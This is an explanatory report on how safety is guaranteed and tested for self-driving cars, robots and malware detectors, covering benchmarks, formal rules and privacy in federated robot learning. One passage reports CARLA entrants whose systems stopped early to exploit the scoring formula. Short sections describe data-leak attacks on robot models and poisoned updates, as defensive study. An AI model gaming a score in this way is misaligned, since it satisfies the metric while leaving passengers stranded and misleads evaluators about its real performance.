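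The guarantee fails if the assumed values are wrong. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the gap is 5 metres too short, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 23 km/h. A larger B would prevent this but require a longer gap. To allow for arbitrarily hard braking, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as a stationary obstacle and keep 65 metres away, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values. Their aim is that the car never causes an accident, but they acknowledge that the rules can't prevent every accident, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from driving into it.

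A worse problem is that the rule relies on measured distances. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, the software never calculates a gap to her, and the car can hit her without breaking the rule. A fallen tree has speed zero, so the rule requires a gap of 65 metres, but this helps only if the car recognises the tree as an obstacle from that far away.

### Speed limits for robots

Robot engineers use a related method, the *control barrier function*. They choose a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger, and then limit how fast h may fall. The rule is

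rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

The smaller h gets, the more slowly it is allowed to decrease. If a robot always moves at the limit, h decays as e^(−αt), which approaches zero but never reaches it.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from a person. Let h be the distance between them minus 0.3 metres, and let α be 2 per second. At a distance of 0.8 metres, h is 0.5 metres and the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s. The limit falls to 0.4 m/s at 0.5 metres and to zero at 0.3 metres. If the robot starts at 0.8 metres and always approaches at the limit, it is about 0.37 metres away after one second.

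A controller can apply such a rule with as little interference as possible by replacing the learned policy's output, at every step, with the closest movement that satisfies the inequality. Finding that movement means solving a *quadratic program*, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) combines the safety condition with a control goal in such a program. The overview *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes uses in automotive safety systems and in walking robots that must place their feet on stepping stones.

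The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the command. In the example, a robot moving at 1 m/s must brake at 2 m/s² to follow the limit, which may be too much if it is carrying a tray of glasses. *Control Barrier Functions* therefore treats limits on the motors as a separate part of the theory. Another weakness, which Xu and colleagues deal with, is that the real machine moves somewhat differently than its equations predict.

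People are harder to account for than motors, because the speed limit applies to the closing speed, which depends on the person's movement as well as the robot's. If a person 0.8 metres away walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the robot has to retreat at 0.5 m/s to satisfy the rule. If a wall is behind it, it can't, and the guarantee no longer holds. Sensor errors matter too, since a sensor that overestimates the distance by 10 centimetres may let the robot come within 0.2 metres of the person instead of 0.3. The rule is also wrong for many useful tasks. A robot that helps someone out of a chair has to touch them, so its engineers must choose another quantity to limit, such as the force it applies, and justify that choice.

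### Malware detectors that ignore padding

Guarantees about small changes are of little use against malware. A doctored photograph has to look normal to a person, so the change must be small. Nobody looks at the bytes of a program, so a malware author can add megabytes of harmless code as long as the program still steals passwords. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) therefore restrict the kinds of change an attacker can make, but not their size.

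Padding works because many detectors let harmless features cancel suspicious ones. For example, a detector might add 5 points if an app secretly forwards text messages, subtract 1 point for each common harmless library, and raise an alarm at 3 points. An attacker who adds three libraries lowers the score to 2 and avoids the alarm. A *monotone* detector has no negative points, so adding content never lowers the score, and padding cannot clear an app that the detector has already flagged.

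Gimenez and colleagues prove that a detector withstands an attacker's changes if it is monotone, meaning that its score never falls when a feature increases, and if the attacker cannot reduce any feature. They also prove a converse, that any detector that withstands a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone one after suitable processing of its features. Some features fail the second condition. Adding code to a file can only raise the number of imported functions, but an attacker can lower the *proportion* of a given byte in the file's text by adding text without it. The researchers tested monotone networks against eight automatic attacks on Windows malware. A network that used EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, withstood the attacks for only 71.5 percent of the malware samples. With 40 features chosen because attackers find them hard to reduce, it withstood them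 for every sample.

The monotone detector was also much worse at telling malicious programs from harmless ones. Given a random program of each kind, it scored the malicious one higher only 69.0 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for an ordinary network with the 40 features and 50 percent for guessing. One reason is that a monotone detector can't count anything in an app's favour. Incer and colleagues had built an earlier monotone detector, and according to *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), the restriction cut its detection rate over time by 13 percent.

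Several groups have tried to lessen this drawback. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* proposes weaker properties for PDF files, for example that an attacker who deletes content in at most two branches of the file's structure cannot evade detection. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) describes a classifier that rates a social-media account as less suspicious the more followers it has, so an attacker who wants a better score has to pay for followers. Gimenez and colleagues built a detector that uses example attacks to learn which combinations of features an attacker can't reduce. It reached 93.0 percent and withstood the attacks on 96 percent of samples, but its guarantee holds only if the training examples include every kind of change an attacker can make.

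*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents the most promising result so far, an Android malware detector called MalSets. It converts each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position. A monotone final stage turns these values into a score, so adding features to an app can never lower its score. The conversion need not be monotone, which leaves the detector much freer to learn. MalSets can also handle text that was not in its training data, which matters because 85 percent of the distinct features in the test period did not occur in the training year. Herzog and colleagues tried five families of attack, none of which evaded the detector, and they report detection on a par with the best ordinary detectors.

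The proof covers only attacks that add content to an app. It excludes attacks that remove or disguise features, which the researchers acknowledge are feasible. For example, it doesn't apply if a malware author encrypts the suspicious part of an app or rewrites it with different functions. It also doesn't help with malware that the detector missed in the first place. The guarantee makes false alarms harder to correct, because adding something like an advertising library to a harmless app can only raise its score.

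### What a guarantee leaves to be tested

Defenders of these methods know that the assumptions can fail, but they argue that a guarantee narrows what remains to be tested. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, for example, want cars to cause at most one death in a billion hours of driving, a thousand times better than their figure for human drivers. By their calculation, showing this through road testing alone would take about a billion hours. They argue that if a proof covers the planning, developers need to check only the sensing, and about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough.

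The saving depends on having separate sensing systems. Suppose two systems each fail dangerously in one hour out of 30,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and showing that each meets its own limit takes roughly 95,000 failure-free hours of testing. But sensors that fail in the same fog do not fail independently, and showing that two systems almost never fail together would again take most of the billion hours.

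Even so, the reply is persuasive. With a proved rule for following other cars, a developer can replace the planner every month without repeating all the road tests, provided that the checker and the sensing stay the same. Some of the remaining questions are also much easier to answer than whether the car is safe. An engineer can measure how hard the car brakes on a wet road, how late the distance sensor reports, and how often drivers ahead brake harder than 8 m/s². Engineers can make similar measurements of a robot's motors and sensors. Whether the camera system will recognise every pedestrian still depends on a learned model, and the proofs available for such models cover pixel changes much smaller than those that weather causes. In malware detection, no measurement can establish how often attackers will do something other than add content.

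## Benchmarks for self-driving vehicles

No proof covers a full-size camera system in fog, so developers test such systems on difficult images and compare the scores. ELSA's driving use case relies on a collection of these images called BRAVO. *BRAVO Challenge* (2024), the organisers' project page, presents it as ELSA's task for robust perception. The task is *semantic segmentation*, in which a model assigns every pixel of a street scene to one of 19 classes, such as road, person, rider, car or sky. Planning software can use the result to locate the edge of the road and any cyclists.

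The model must also give a confidence value for each pixel, because the 19 classes don't cover everything that may lie on a road. If a mattress has fallen off a lorry, the model has to put it in one of these classes, even though none fits. If the confidence is low, the planner can at least slow the vehicle down.

### The BRAVO images

*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports that teams sent in nearly 100 submissions. In the first of two tracks, they could train only on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street photographs, mostly from German cities. In the second, they could combine seven collections, including ones of Indian streets and video game scenes. The rules forbade using generative models to make extra training images, which kept teams from training on imitations of the test.

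The test images come in six subsets:

- ACDC: real streets in fog, rain and snow and at night.
- SMIYC: real scenes with objects that rarely appear on a road.
- Synrain: 500 Cityscapes scenes with artificial raindrops on the lens.
- Synobjs: 656 Cityscapes scenes into which software has painted objects of 26 unfamiliar kinds.
- Synflare: 308 Cityscapes scenes with artificial glare.
- Out-of-context: 329 Cityscapes scenes in which random backgrounds replace the road and the pavement.

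The artificial subsets let researchers change one thing at a time, but they all start from the Cityscapes validation photographs, so the camera and style of street match those in the models' training data. Only ACDC and SMIYC include other places. The four artificial subsets contain 1,793 images, many of which show the same street with a different alteration. Even if all the images were independent, a perfect score would show only that a model fails on fewer than about one such image in 600, by the formula for failure-free testing. None of the subsets contains deliberate attacks, such as a doctored road sign.

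### How the score works

BRAVO gives each model a semantic score for ordinary pixels and an out-of-distribution score for unknown objects.

The semantic score combines six measures, only one of which is accuracy, measured by *mean intersection over union* (mIoU). For each class, the organisers divide the number of pixels that both the model and the correct labels assign to the class by the number that either assigns to it. They then average the results over the classes. If a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 1,000, of which 800 are right, the overlap is 800, the union is 1,200, and the result is 67 percent. Averaging over classes gives people as much weight as the sky, although the sky covers far more pixels.

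The other five measures concern confidence. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Another measure counts the wrong pixels that pass a confidence threshold set to accept 95 percent of the correct ones. The remaining three summarise how well confidence separates correct from wrong pixels across all thresholds.

For unknown objects, three similar measures test whether the model is less confident about the object, such as a mattress, than about the road around it. BRAVO uses one confidence value for both doubt about which class fits and doubt about whether any class fits. The organisers leave the brightest parts of the artificial glare out of the semantic score because nobody could label them from the image, so the model isn't penalised for missing a pedestrian completely hidden by the glare.

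The final BRAVO index is the *harmonic mean* of the semantic score S and the out-of-distribution score O:

BRAVO index = 2 × S × O / (S + O)

The 2024 winner scored 69.8 on ordinary pixels and 88.1 on unknown objects. Its index, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 69.8 × 88.1 / 157.9 = 77.9, about a point below the ordinary average of 79.0. Another entry, PhyFea, used a standard network retrained with rules about what is physically possible in a street scene. It scored 66.3 on ordinary pixels, close to the winner, but only 22.5 on unknown objects. Its ordinary average would be 44.4, but its index is 2 × 66.3 × 22.5 / 88.8 = 33.6. The harmonic mean stays close to the weaker score, which suits a safety test because a car that labels streets well but is confidently wrong about a fallen load is dangerous.

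### What the 2024 challenge found

*First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) describes a simple winning model. The team took DINOv2, a large model already trained on a vast collection of unlabelled images, added one linear layer to convert its internal features into the 19 classes, and trained the whole model on Cityscapes. The result scored 77.9, which is 16.7 points above the next team in the organisers' table (61.2). The paper's own table includes another entry at 67.8, which would reduce the lead to 10.1 points.

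Pretraining accounts for much of this lead. A small DINOv2 model scored 69.9, while a network of the same size and design, with the same linear layer but pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet, scored 54.1. Most of the difference was in unknown objects, where the scores were 70.6 and 47.6. Increasing model size helped only up to a point, and the largest DINOv2 model did slightly worse than the second largest. An entry called "Model selection" did better than every DINOv2 model on the scenes with artificial rain, glare and random backgrounds, but it lost overall because it scored only 58.5 on unknown objects.

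Vu and colleagues found no correlation between the two scores across the submissions (R = −0.05), so a developer can't assume that a model which labels streets well will also notice the mattress. But many of the submissions are variants from the same few teams, so the result reflects the methods people tried in 2024 and may not hold for segmentation in general.

The BRAVO organisers were most surprised that the second track, which allowed additional data sets, produced no better results than the first. However, the tracks had different entrants, and the Eindhoven group, which won the first, does not appear among the results of the second. Only two teams' results allow a closer comparison. One team's mixture of models fell from 61.1 to 58.8 with more data, while the other team's PixOOD model, in the same configuration, rose from 59.4 to 60.8. PixOOD got better at ordinary pixels but worse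 at unknown objects. The first track's restriction to Cityscapes was also looser than it sounds, because DINOv2 had already been trained on a vast number of images, which probably included some of the objects that BRAVO counts as unknown.

How the models rank depends heavily on the choice of measures. The most accurate model in Kerssies and colleagues' table, another of their own, combined the largest DINOv2 with a more elaborate final stage called Mask2Former. It had an mIoU of 78.2 and was also the best at detecting unknown objects, with a score of 92.1. Yet its index was only 64.5, because its confidence was a poor guide to its errors on ordinary pixels, which lowered its semantic score to 49.7. The small network pretrained on ImageNet had a higher semantic score, 62.8, even though it labelled streets far less accurately, with an mIoU of just 44.9. Kerssies and colleagues point out that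 one of the confidence measures tends to fall when errors are rare, which may be part of the reason. A carmaker that chose by the index alone would reject the model with the best labels and the best detection of unknown objects, which could well be a mistake.

Good calibration does not solve the problem either. The winner's calibration error was 2.0 points, averaged over the difficult subsets, but a threshold that accepts 95 percent of its correct pixels also accepts 39 percent of its wrong ones. An ensemble from McGill University had a calibration error of 52.7 points, yet it separated correct from wrong pixels slightly better, accepting 35 percent of the wrong ones by the same measure. Engineers can often correct confidence values that are too high or too low throughout, but that correction does not fix a poor ranking of pixels by confidence. For unknown objects, a threshold at which the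 winner catches 95 percent of object pixels also flags 13 percent of normal ones. In an image of two million pixels, that could be a quarter of a million false alarms.

### BRAVO after 2024

*U-SEG* (2026), a study of uncertainty in segmentation inspired partly by the BRAVO results, did not find DINOv2 as dominant as it was in BRAVO, and other pretrained networks often matched or beat it. Despite many attempts, the researchers could not get DINOv2 to match an older, basic network on Cityscapes. They blame the lack of variety in Cityscapes, because a small DINOv2 easily beat the same network on a more varied data set. Since the Eindhoven group did get good results from Cityscapes, the details of training probably matter too. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a successor model, also reports Cityscapes results with a single linear layer, but it gives them in mIoU, which does not measure confidence.

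For 2025, the organisers added a third track, in which teams could train only on synthetic images. UNCV Workshop's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) lists a first deadline in June 2025 and a second round planned for a conference that autumn. No results paper like the one for 2024 seems to have followed, and the announcement for the workshop's September 2026 meeting, UNCV Workshop (2026), doesn't mention the challenge. The 2024 ranking, now two years old, is therefore the latest full one.

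Other groups have continued parts of the work. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses BRAVO's artificial rain, glare and objects to test monitors that warn of unfamiliar inputs and could trigger a runtime safeguard. *The RoboDrive Challenge* (2024) covers sensor malfunctions as well as bad weather. The URVIS Workshop's *URVIS 2026 Challenge* (2026) adds radar, lidar and event-camera data to ordinary images and gives bad weather extra weight. It ranks entries only on segmentation quality, without BRAVO's separate test of confidence. The omission is a loss because confidence seems to be least reliable when it is most needed. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* reports that a shift in the data weakens both the filtering of uncertain pixels and a statistical method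 for limiting errors, and it recommends continuous monitoring and recalibration.

### From labelled pixels to driving

A perfect segmentation is not enough to steer a car, because it doesn't give a pedestrian's distance or walking direction, and the planner may estimate both incorrectly. The segmentation score also doesn't weight errors by severity. Missing a child 40 metres away hardly changes it, because the child fills fewer than a thousand of the two million pixels in a Cityscapes image.

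BRAVO doesn't measure computation speed either. The winning version of DINOv2 divides each image into four times as many patches as the standard version, which takes more computing and raises the index from 77.2 to 77.9. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so the slower model could easily be the worse choice.

Researchers therefore also test planners, most cheaply with recordings of human driving. The planner receives the sensor data from one moment and proposes a path for the next few seconds. The score is the distance between this path and the one the human driver took. Such a test is *open-loop* because the proposed path does not affect the sensor data the planner receives next.

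If a planner drifts 10 centimetres to the right every second, its error in an open-loop test never grows beyond a few tens of centimetres, because each prediction starts from the human driver's position in the middle of the lane. On the road, the drift adds up, and a car 1.8 metres wide starting in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane crosses the line in less than nine seconds. The test can also give a good planner a bad score. If the human waited behind a parked van that the planner would have passed safely, the two paths lie far apart, which the test counts as error.

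*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) compared networks' error on recorded data with their driving in a simulator, and found that two networks with the same error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found one reason in nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings. Much of the driving in nuScenes is so simple that a planner can do well by relying on the vehicle's current speed and motion, with little use of the cameras, even though such a planner would drive into a stopped lorry.

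nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded traffic, made closed-loop tests of planning possible on a large scale. According to OpenDriveLab (2023), the research group that ran a nuPlan competition, earlier benchmarks had dealt mainly with short-term forecasts in open-loop tests. The winners of the 2023 competition, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, report in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) that the two goals conflict. The best open-loop forecasts came from a model that saw only the centre line of its lane and no other traffic at all, while simple hand-written rules did very well in the closed loop. This is strong evidence against choosing a planner by its match with recorded paths. But nuPlan supplies the planner with the positions of other vehicles, so its closed-loop scores assume that the cameras have missed nothing.

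NAVSIM is a compromise that keeps real camera images. The planner sees one recorded moment and commits itself to a path for four seconds, and a simple simulation in plan view checks what would happen. The first version calculates

score = C × R × (5 × progress + 5 × time margin + 2 × comfort) / 12

where C is zero if the car causes a collision with another road user, R is zero if it leaves the drivable area, and both are otherwise normally one. A car that covers 60 percent of the possible distance, with full marks for margin and comfort, gets 0.83. A car that stays put gets 0.58. Because the score doesn't require the human driver's exact path, it is fairer to a planner that passes the parked van. Still, four seconds are too short for many mistakes to build up, and in this version the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does.

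The second version, which OpenDriveLab (2025) used for a competition, adds traffic that reacts and artificial camera views from positions the recording car never reached. The benchmark can now test whether a planner recovers after drifting to the right.

Bench2Drive runs fully closed-loop tests in CARLA, a driving simulator with computer-generated streets. Earlier CARLA tests had routes of 7 to 10 kilometres, with so many difficult situations that hardly any system could finish without a fault. Bench2Drive has 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of situation, such as a car cutting in, which makes it easier to tell what a system does badly. In June 2026, its leaderboard included Hydra-NeXt at 73.86 and DriveAdapter at 64.22, on a scale where 100 means completing every route without an infraction.

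| Test | What the system receives | Do its actions change what it sees? | Do others react? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRAVO | Single photographs, some altered | No driving involved | No |
| nuPlan, closed-loop | Positions of road users and a map | Yes | In some tests |
| NAVSIM, first version | Real sensor data from one moment | No | No |
| NAVSIM, second version | Real data and artificial new views | Partly | Yes |
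| Bench2Drive | Computer-generated sensor data | Yes | Yes |

A closed-loop score can also mislead. CARLA's leaderboard used to multiply a car's score by a penalty for each infraction. If the penalty for hitting another car is 0.6, a car that finishes the route but hits two cars scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36, while one that stops halfway without a collision scores 50. Some entrants worked out the best moment to stop, although doing so on a motorway would leave the passengers stationary in fast traffic. The organisers changed the formula so that stopping early no longer helped.

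### Making rare dangers common

Even in a realistic simulator, most of the test time goes to uneventful driving unless the tester uses accelerated testing. Feng, Sun and colleagues developed the most ambitious version so far in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the simulated drivers around the tested car to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments that matter most.

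The correction for the added danger is called *importance sampling*. If p is how often an event happens on the road and q is how often it happens in the test, each crash that follows from the event counts as p/q of a crash. Suppose the car in front brakes hard in one encounter out of 10,000 on the road, and in one out of ten in the simulator. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. In 10,000 simulated encounters, about 1,000 involve hard braking. If the tested car crashes in 20 of these, the estimated rate is 20 × 0.001 / 10,000, or two crashes per million encounters. With hard braking at its natural rate, the tester would need about ten million encounters to observe 20 crashes, a thousand times as many.

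Choosing the manoeuvres is the difficult part. A nearby vehicle could do something dangerous at any moment, but at nearly all moments this would have no effect, and the irrelevant data makes it hard for a program to learn. Feng and colleagues removed the moments without danger from the training data and joined the remaining ones. They report that the method speeds up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 without biasing the crash rate. If the same speed-up applied to deaths, RAND's 275 million miles would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000.

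"Without bias" here means relative to the model of normal traffic that supplies p. If real drivers brake hard twice as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate in the example is four per million, and further simulation won't reveal the mistake. Feng and colleagues also tested a real automated car on closed tracks, surrounded by virtual vehicles. These tests check the car's decisions and its actual brakes, but not whether its cameras would detect the other vehicles, because virtual vehicles reflect no light.

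### How well simulators predict the road

There is much less evidence that simulators predict real driving than that they disagree with open-loop scores. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind NAVSIM's second version, reports that the method's scores explain about 80 percent of the variation in closed-loop results (R² = 0.8), compared with 70 percent for the best earlier open-loop method. This gain is useful to researchers who can't run full simulations. However, the closed-loop results come from another simulator, so the 80 percent measures agreement between two simulations, and both could differ from real driving in the same way.

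In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2022) ran the same driving networks on a small physical model car and on its *digital twin*, a detailed and faithful virtual copy. Some results carried over, making physical tests unnecessary in those cases, but important differences in behaviour remained. The gap is probably no smaller for a full-size car in city traffic, where a simulator must also imitate people.

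Some of the gap comes from how simulated scenes look, and researchers can study this separately. *The Constant Eye* (2026) redraws NAVSIM scenes in ten visual styles. Five styles are available for training a comparison model, and the final test uses only the other five. A fall in the score from the original images to the redrawn ones shows how far a planner depends on a scene's appearance. But a planner that does well in all ten styles may still misjudge what a cyclist will do next.

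For now, simulators are more convincing as a filter than as a final test. The University of Tartu's *Rally Estonia Challenge 2023 Results* (2023) describes a small example in which 27 students trained networks to drive on Estonian rally roads and the organisers first evaluated the networks in a simulator. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, still uses physical tests and is making them less predictable. Perez's *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* explains that, under the 2026 protocol, testers vary the standard crash-avoidance scenarios, for example by slightly changing the other vehicle's speed or by having a person drive in place of a steering robot. Performance must not get worse under these variations. The protocol often relies on field data to assess perception in complex real conditions, which suggests that a test track can't reproduce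 those conditions well enough. Crash rates from cars in everyday traffic would be the best check on a simulator, if its developers published their predictions first.

### End-to-end and language-based driving systems

Most of these tests assume that a car first identifies objects and then plans. An *end-to-end* system is a single network that turns camera images into a path or steering commands. It can avoid the errors caused by one component passing incomplete information to the next. But it may never produce a list of pedestrians or a map of labelled pixels, so BRAVO can't score it directly. When it fails to brake, an engineer can't easily tell whether it failed to detect the pedestrian or misjudged the distance. The proved rule for following distance is also hard to apply, because it needs a measured gap. A developer who wants that safeguard has to add separate sensing and test it too.

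nuPlan's shortcut of supplying the positions of other vehicles no longer works for such a system, because the simulator has to produce every camera image. Any flaw in the images can change the driving, in either direction. Closed-loop tests thus become more necessary for end-to-end systems and also harder to trust.

Some newer systems include a language model, which can describe the scene or answer questions about it. In the "Driving with Language" track of *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), teams get points for answering multiple-choice and open questions about driving. Correct answers matter because a system that can't tell that a pedestrian is about to cross will probably not brake for her. But a system may answer correctly and still fail to brake, and its explanation may not match the actual cause of its steering command. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) offers a robustness benchmark for this kind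 of model. Bench2Drive's leaderboard scores language-based systems on their driving, like all the others. In June 2026, two of them, ReCogDrive (71.36) and ReasonPlan (64.01), scored in the same range as systems without a language model.

Large pretrained models also make it harder to know whether a test is new to them. If a network was trained only on Cityscapes, a tester can check which objects were in its training data. Hardly anyone can do this for a model trained on a large part of the internet, which may include the test images. The URVIS organisers allowed each team three submissions in the final phase, which limits how far teams can adjust a model to the test but doesn't help if the model was trained on the images years earlier. New recordings from places and seasons that no existing data set covers would be a better safeguard, but they are expensive, and each one loses its value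 once its images are online.

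## Benchmarks for robots that work and learn around people

Homes vary too much for anyone to program a household robot in advance for every kitchen. ELSA's robotics use case therefore concerns robots that learn a task from a person who demonstrates it. ELSA specifies that the robots should learn safely and protect the personal data of the people who teach them. PAL Robotics tests the methods in real settings on TIAGo, its wheeled robot with an arm.

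Someone who shows a robot how to set the table has to let its cameras record her kitchen and her movements. After a few weeks, the recordings also show when she eats and who visits her, which is a reason to keep them at home. But a robot that learns only from her has few examples, and a movement it has seen five times is more likely to go wrong near a person than one it has seen five thousand times. Physical safety is therefore a reason to combine her recordings with everyone else's.

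### How shared training can leak private data

*Federated learning* is meant to satisfy both demands. A server sends the same model to every robot. Each robot trains its copy on its own recordings, which stay in the home, and returns only the adjusted weights. The server averages them:

new weights = (n₁·w₁ + n₂·w₂ + … + n_K·w_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

Here w_k stands for the weights from robot k, and n_k for the number of examples it trained on, so a home with 200 demonstrations counts twice as much as a home with 100. The robots receive the average and start the next round from it.

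The updates, however, carry traces of the recordings. In *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning*, Bhujel, Shi and colleagues (2026) reconstructed robots' camera views from the updates the robots sent, and recovered their actions almost perfectly. The images were rough, with a typical brightness error of about 29 on a scale from 0 to 255, but they warn that a sequence of such images can reveal the layout of a room and where the robot lingered. Their result assumes that the server receives a separate update for every step the robot takes. Robots that train for a while and send one combined update may reveal less. *Secure aggregation*, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of many updates, would hide the individual updates.

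The finished model can also leak information about its training data, however well the robots protected their updates. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested whether an outsider can tell if a particular demonstration was in the training data. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements. For OpenVLA, a widely used model, the movements alone were enough to identify about 70 percent of the individual steps used in training, at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Identification of whole demonstrations was nearly perfect.

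The outsider must already have the demonstration, so this attack can confirm that a model was trained on it but can't reveal a kitchen the outsider has never seen. Confirmation can still be harmful if the demonstration comes from a patient's care. The models were also easy targets, because developers usually fine-tune them many times on the same small set of demonstrations. Peng and colleagues point out that the owner of a data set could use the same test to discover that somebody had trained on it without permission.

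### What differential privacy costs

*Differential privacy* limits both kinds of leak by adding random noise during training. *Privacy Preserving Gossip Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in a single record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

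If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, adding one record makes any result at most about 11 percent more likely, so an outsider who sees the result learns very little about whether the record was there. The protection weakens with every update. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so 30 updates at 0.1 give a total of 3, and a result may then be 20 times as likely with the record as without it.

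How much the noise harms the model depends on who adds it. Suppose 100 robots each report the height at which their user prefers to be handed a cup, and each robot adds noise of about 10 centimetres to its own report. The average is then off by about 1 centimetre. If a trusted server instead adds up the true heights and applies the same amount of noise once, to the sum, the average is off by about 1 millimetre. ELSA notes that the first arrangement, in which nobody trusts anybody, leads to poor models, and presents secure aggregation as a possible way to get close to the accuracy of the second without a trusted server.

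This creates another conflict with safety. One participant might send a poisoned update that teaches the robots to swing their arms too fast. A server that receives only the sum of the updates can't identify the poisoned one, and ELSA acknowledges that many defences against poisoning are incompatible with secure aggregation. Even a server that receives each update separately may struggle to identify an attack, because a legitimate update from an unusual home can look like one. For example, a wheelchair user's robot learns to hand over cups at a height that no other robot uses.

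A "record" in the definition should also cover everything one person has contributed. A demonstration contains hundreds of camera images, and protecting each image separately does little for a person who appears in all of them. Covering all of a person's data takes more noise, and it is unclear what counts as one person's contribution when a couple share a robot and often have guests.

Testing alone can't establish that a method is differentially private, since the definition covers every possible pair of data sets. ELSA therefore calls for a proof, together with staged attacks that may expose mistakes in the software. For a benchmark, the agenda favours fixing the level of privacy and comparing how well the models work at that level, because legal requirements determine how much privacy is needed.

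### FLAME, the robotics benchmark

ELSA promised at least one competition for every use case, but no results of a robotics competition appear to be public. The published benchmark is *FLAME* (Bou Betran, Longhini and colleagues, 2025), by KTH researchers whom ELSA partly funded. They describe it as the first benchmark for federated learning of robotic manipulation (handling objects).

FLAME has four simulated tasks: sliding a block to a target, closing a box, placing an object on a square peg and scooping with a spatula. Each task has 420 versions of the scene, which differ in colour, texture, lighting and camera position, with 100 demonstrations per version. Each version represents one robot with its own private data. The researchers used 400 versions for training, 10 for choosing the best model and 10 for the final test. In each of 30 training rounds, the server picked 20 robots at random,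 so on average about 86 of the 400 never took part.

| Task | Error in predicted movements, simple averaging | Success rate, simple averaging | Best success rate of the four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide the block | 2.6 | 24% | 28% |
| Close the box | 6.2 | 84% | 86% |
| Place the object on the peg | 31.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Scoop with the spatula | 3.9 | 0% | 0% |

The first column of figures compares the model's movements with those in recorded demonstrations and, like an open-loop test of a car, is a poor guide to success. The model predicted the scooping movements more closely than the box-closing ones, yet it never succeeded at scooping, because small errors are more likely to cause failure in precise tasks. The description suggests that each figure comes from 50 attempts. If so, the difference between 84 and 86 percent is one more closed box, which is too small to be meaningful.

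More robots and more demonstrations per robot both improved the block-sliding results. Longer training on each robot helped only up to 25 passes through its data. Bou Betran and colleagues suspect that beyond this point each robot becomes too specialised to its own surroundings for the average to work well. They report no results for the same network trained on all the data in one place, so their experiments can't show how much of the failure comes from federated learning and how much from the small network and its 64-by-64-pixel images.

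FLAME covers little of what the use case set out to test. A scripted program gave the demonstrations, so no human teacher's privacy needed protecting. The researchers neither added differential privacy nor measured leaks. Krum, one of the four averaging methods, is a defence against sabotage, but the researchers did not simulate an attack. No people appear in the scenes, and the paper reports no trial on TIAGo or any other physical robot. The organisers were aware of the wider problem, since KTH's *ELSA Webinar* (2024) had talks on safe robot learning, privacy and interpretable models, with a speaker from PAL Robotics.

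Later systems haven't filled the gap. *FedVLA* (2025) applies federated learning to vision-language-action models. *RoboFL* (2026) does something similar for models that also predict how a scene will change, and includes trials on real robots. It claims no formal privacy guarantee and warns that the updates may still leak information. *SoK* (2026), a review of security and privacy in robots that use large pretrained models, calls the available privacy protections fragmented. Some of the methods it describes are much simpler than differential privacy. For example, a robot can choose a route through the house that exposes less of what people are doing, so it collects less private information that could leak.

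### Trial and error under a cost limit

Robots can also learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Some of the actions it tries will be mistakes, and near people some of those mistakes would cause injuries. *Safe exploration* means trying to learn without causing too much harm. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a standard test for this. Simulated robots have to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards and fragile objects.

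The robot receives a reward r and a separate cost c at every step. With E for the average over many episodes, the task is to find a way of behaving, π, that solves

maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Many methods turn this into a single score, reward − λ × (cost − d), where λ sets the penalty for exceeding the limit d. The training program raises λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it when the cost falls below. Ray and colleagues found that this simple approach kept to the limit more reliably than a more sophisticated method designed to satisfy it at every update. Safety-Gymnasium, by Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), extends the tests to camera images and multiple robots, and includes a library of 16 learning methods.

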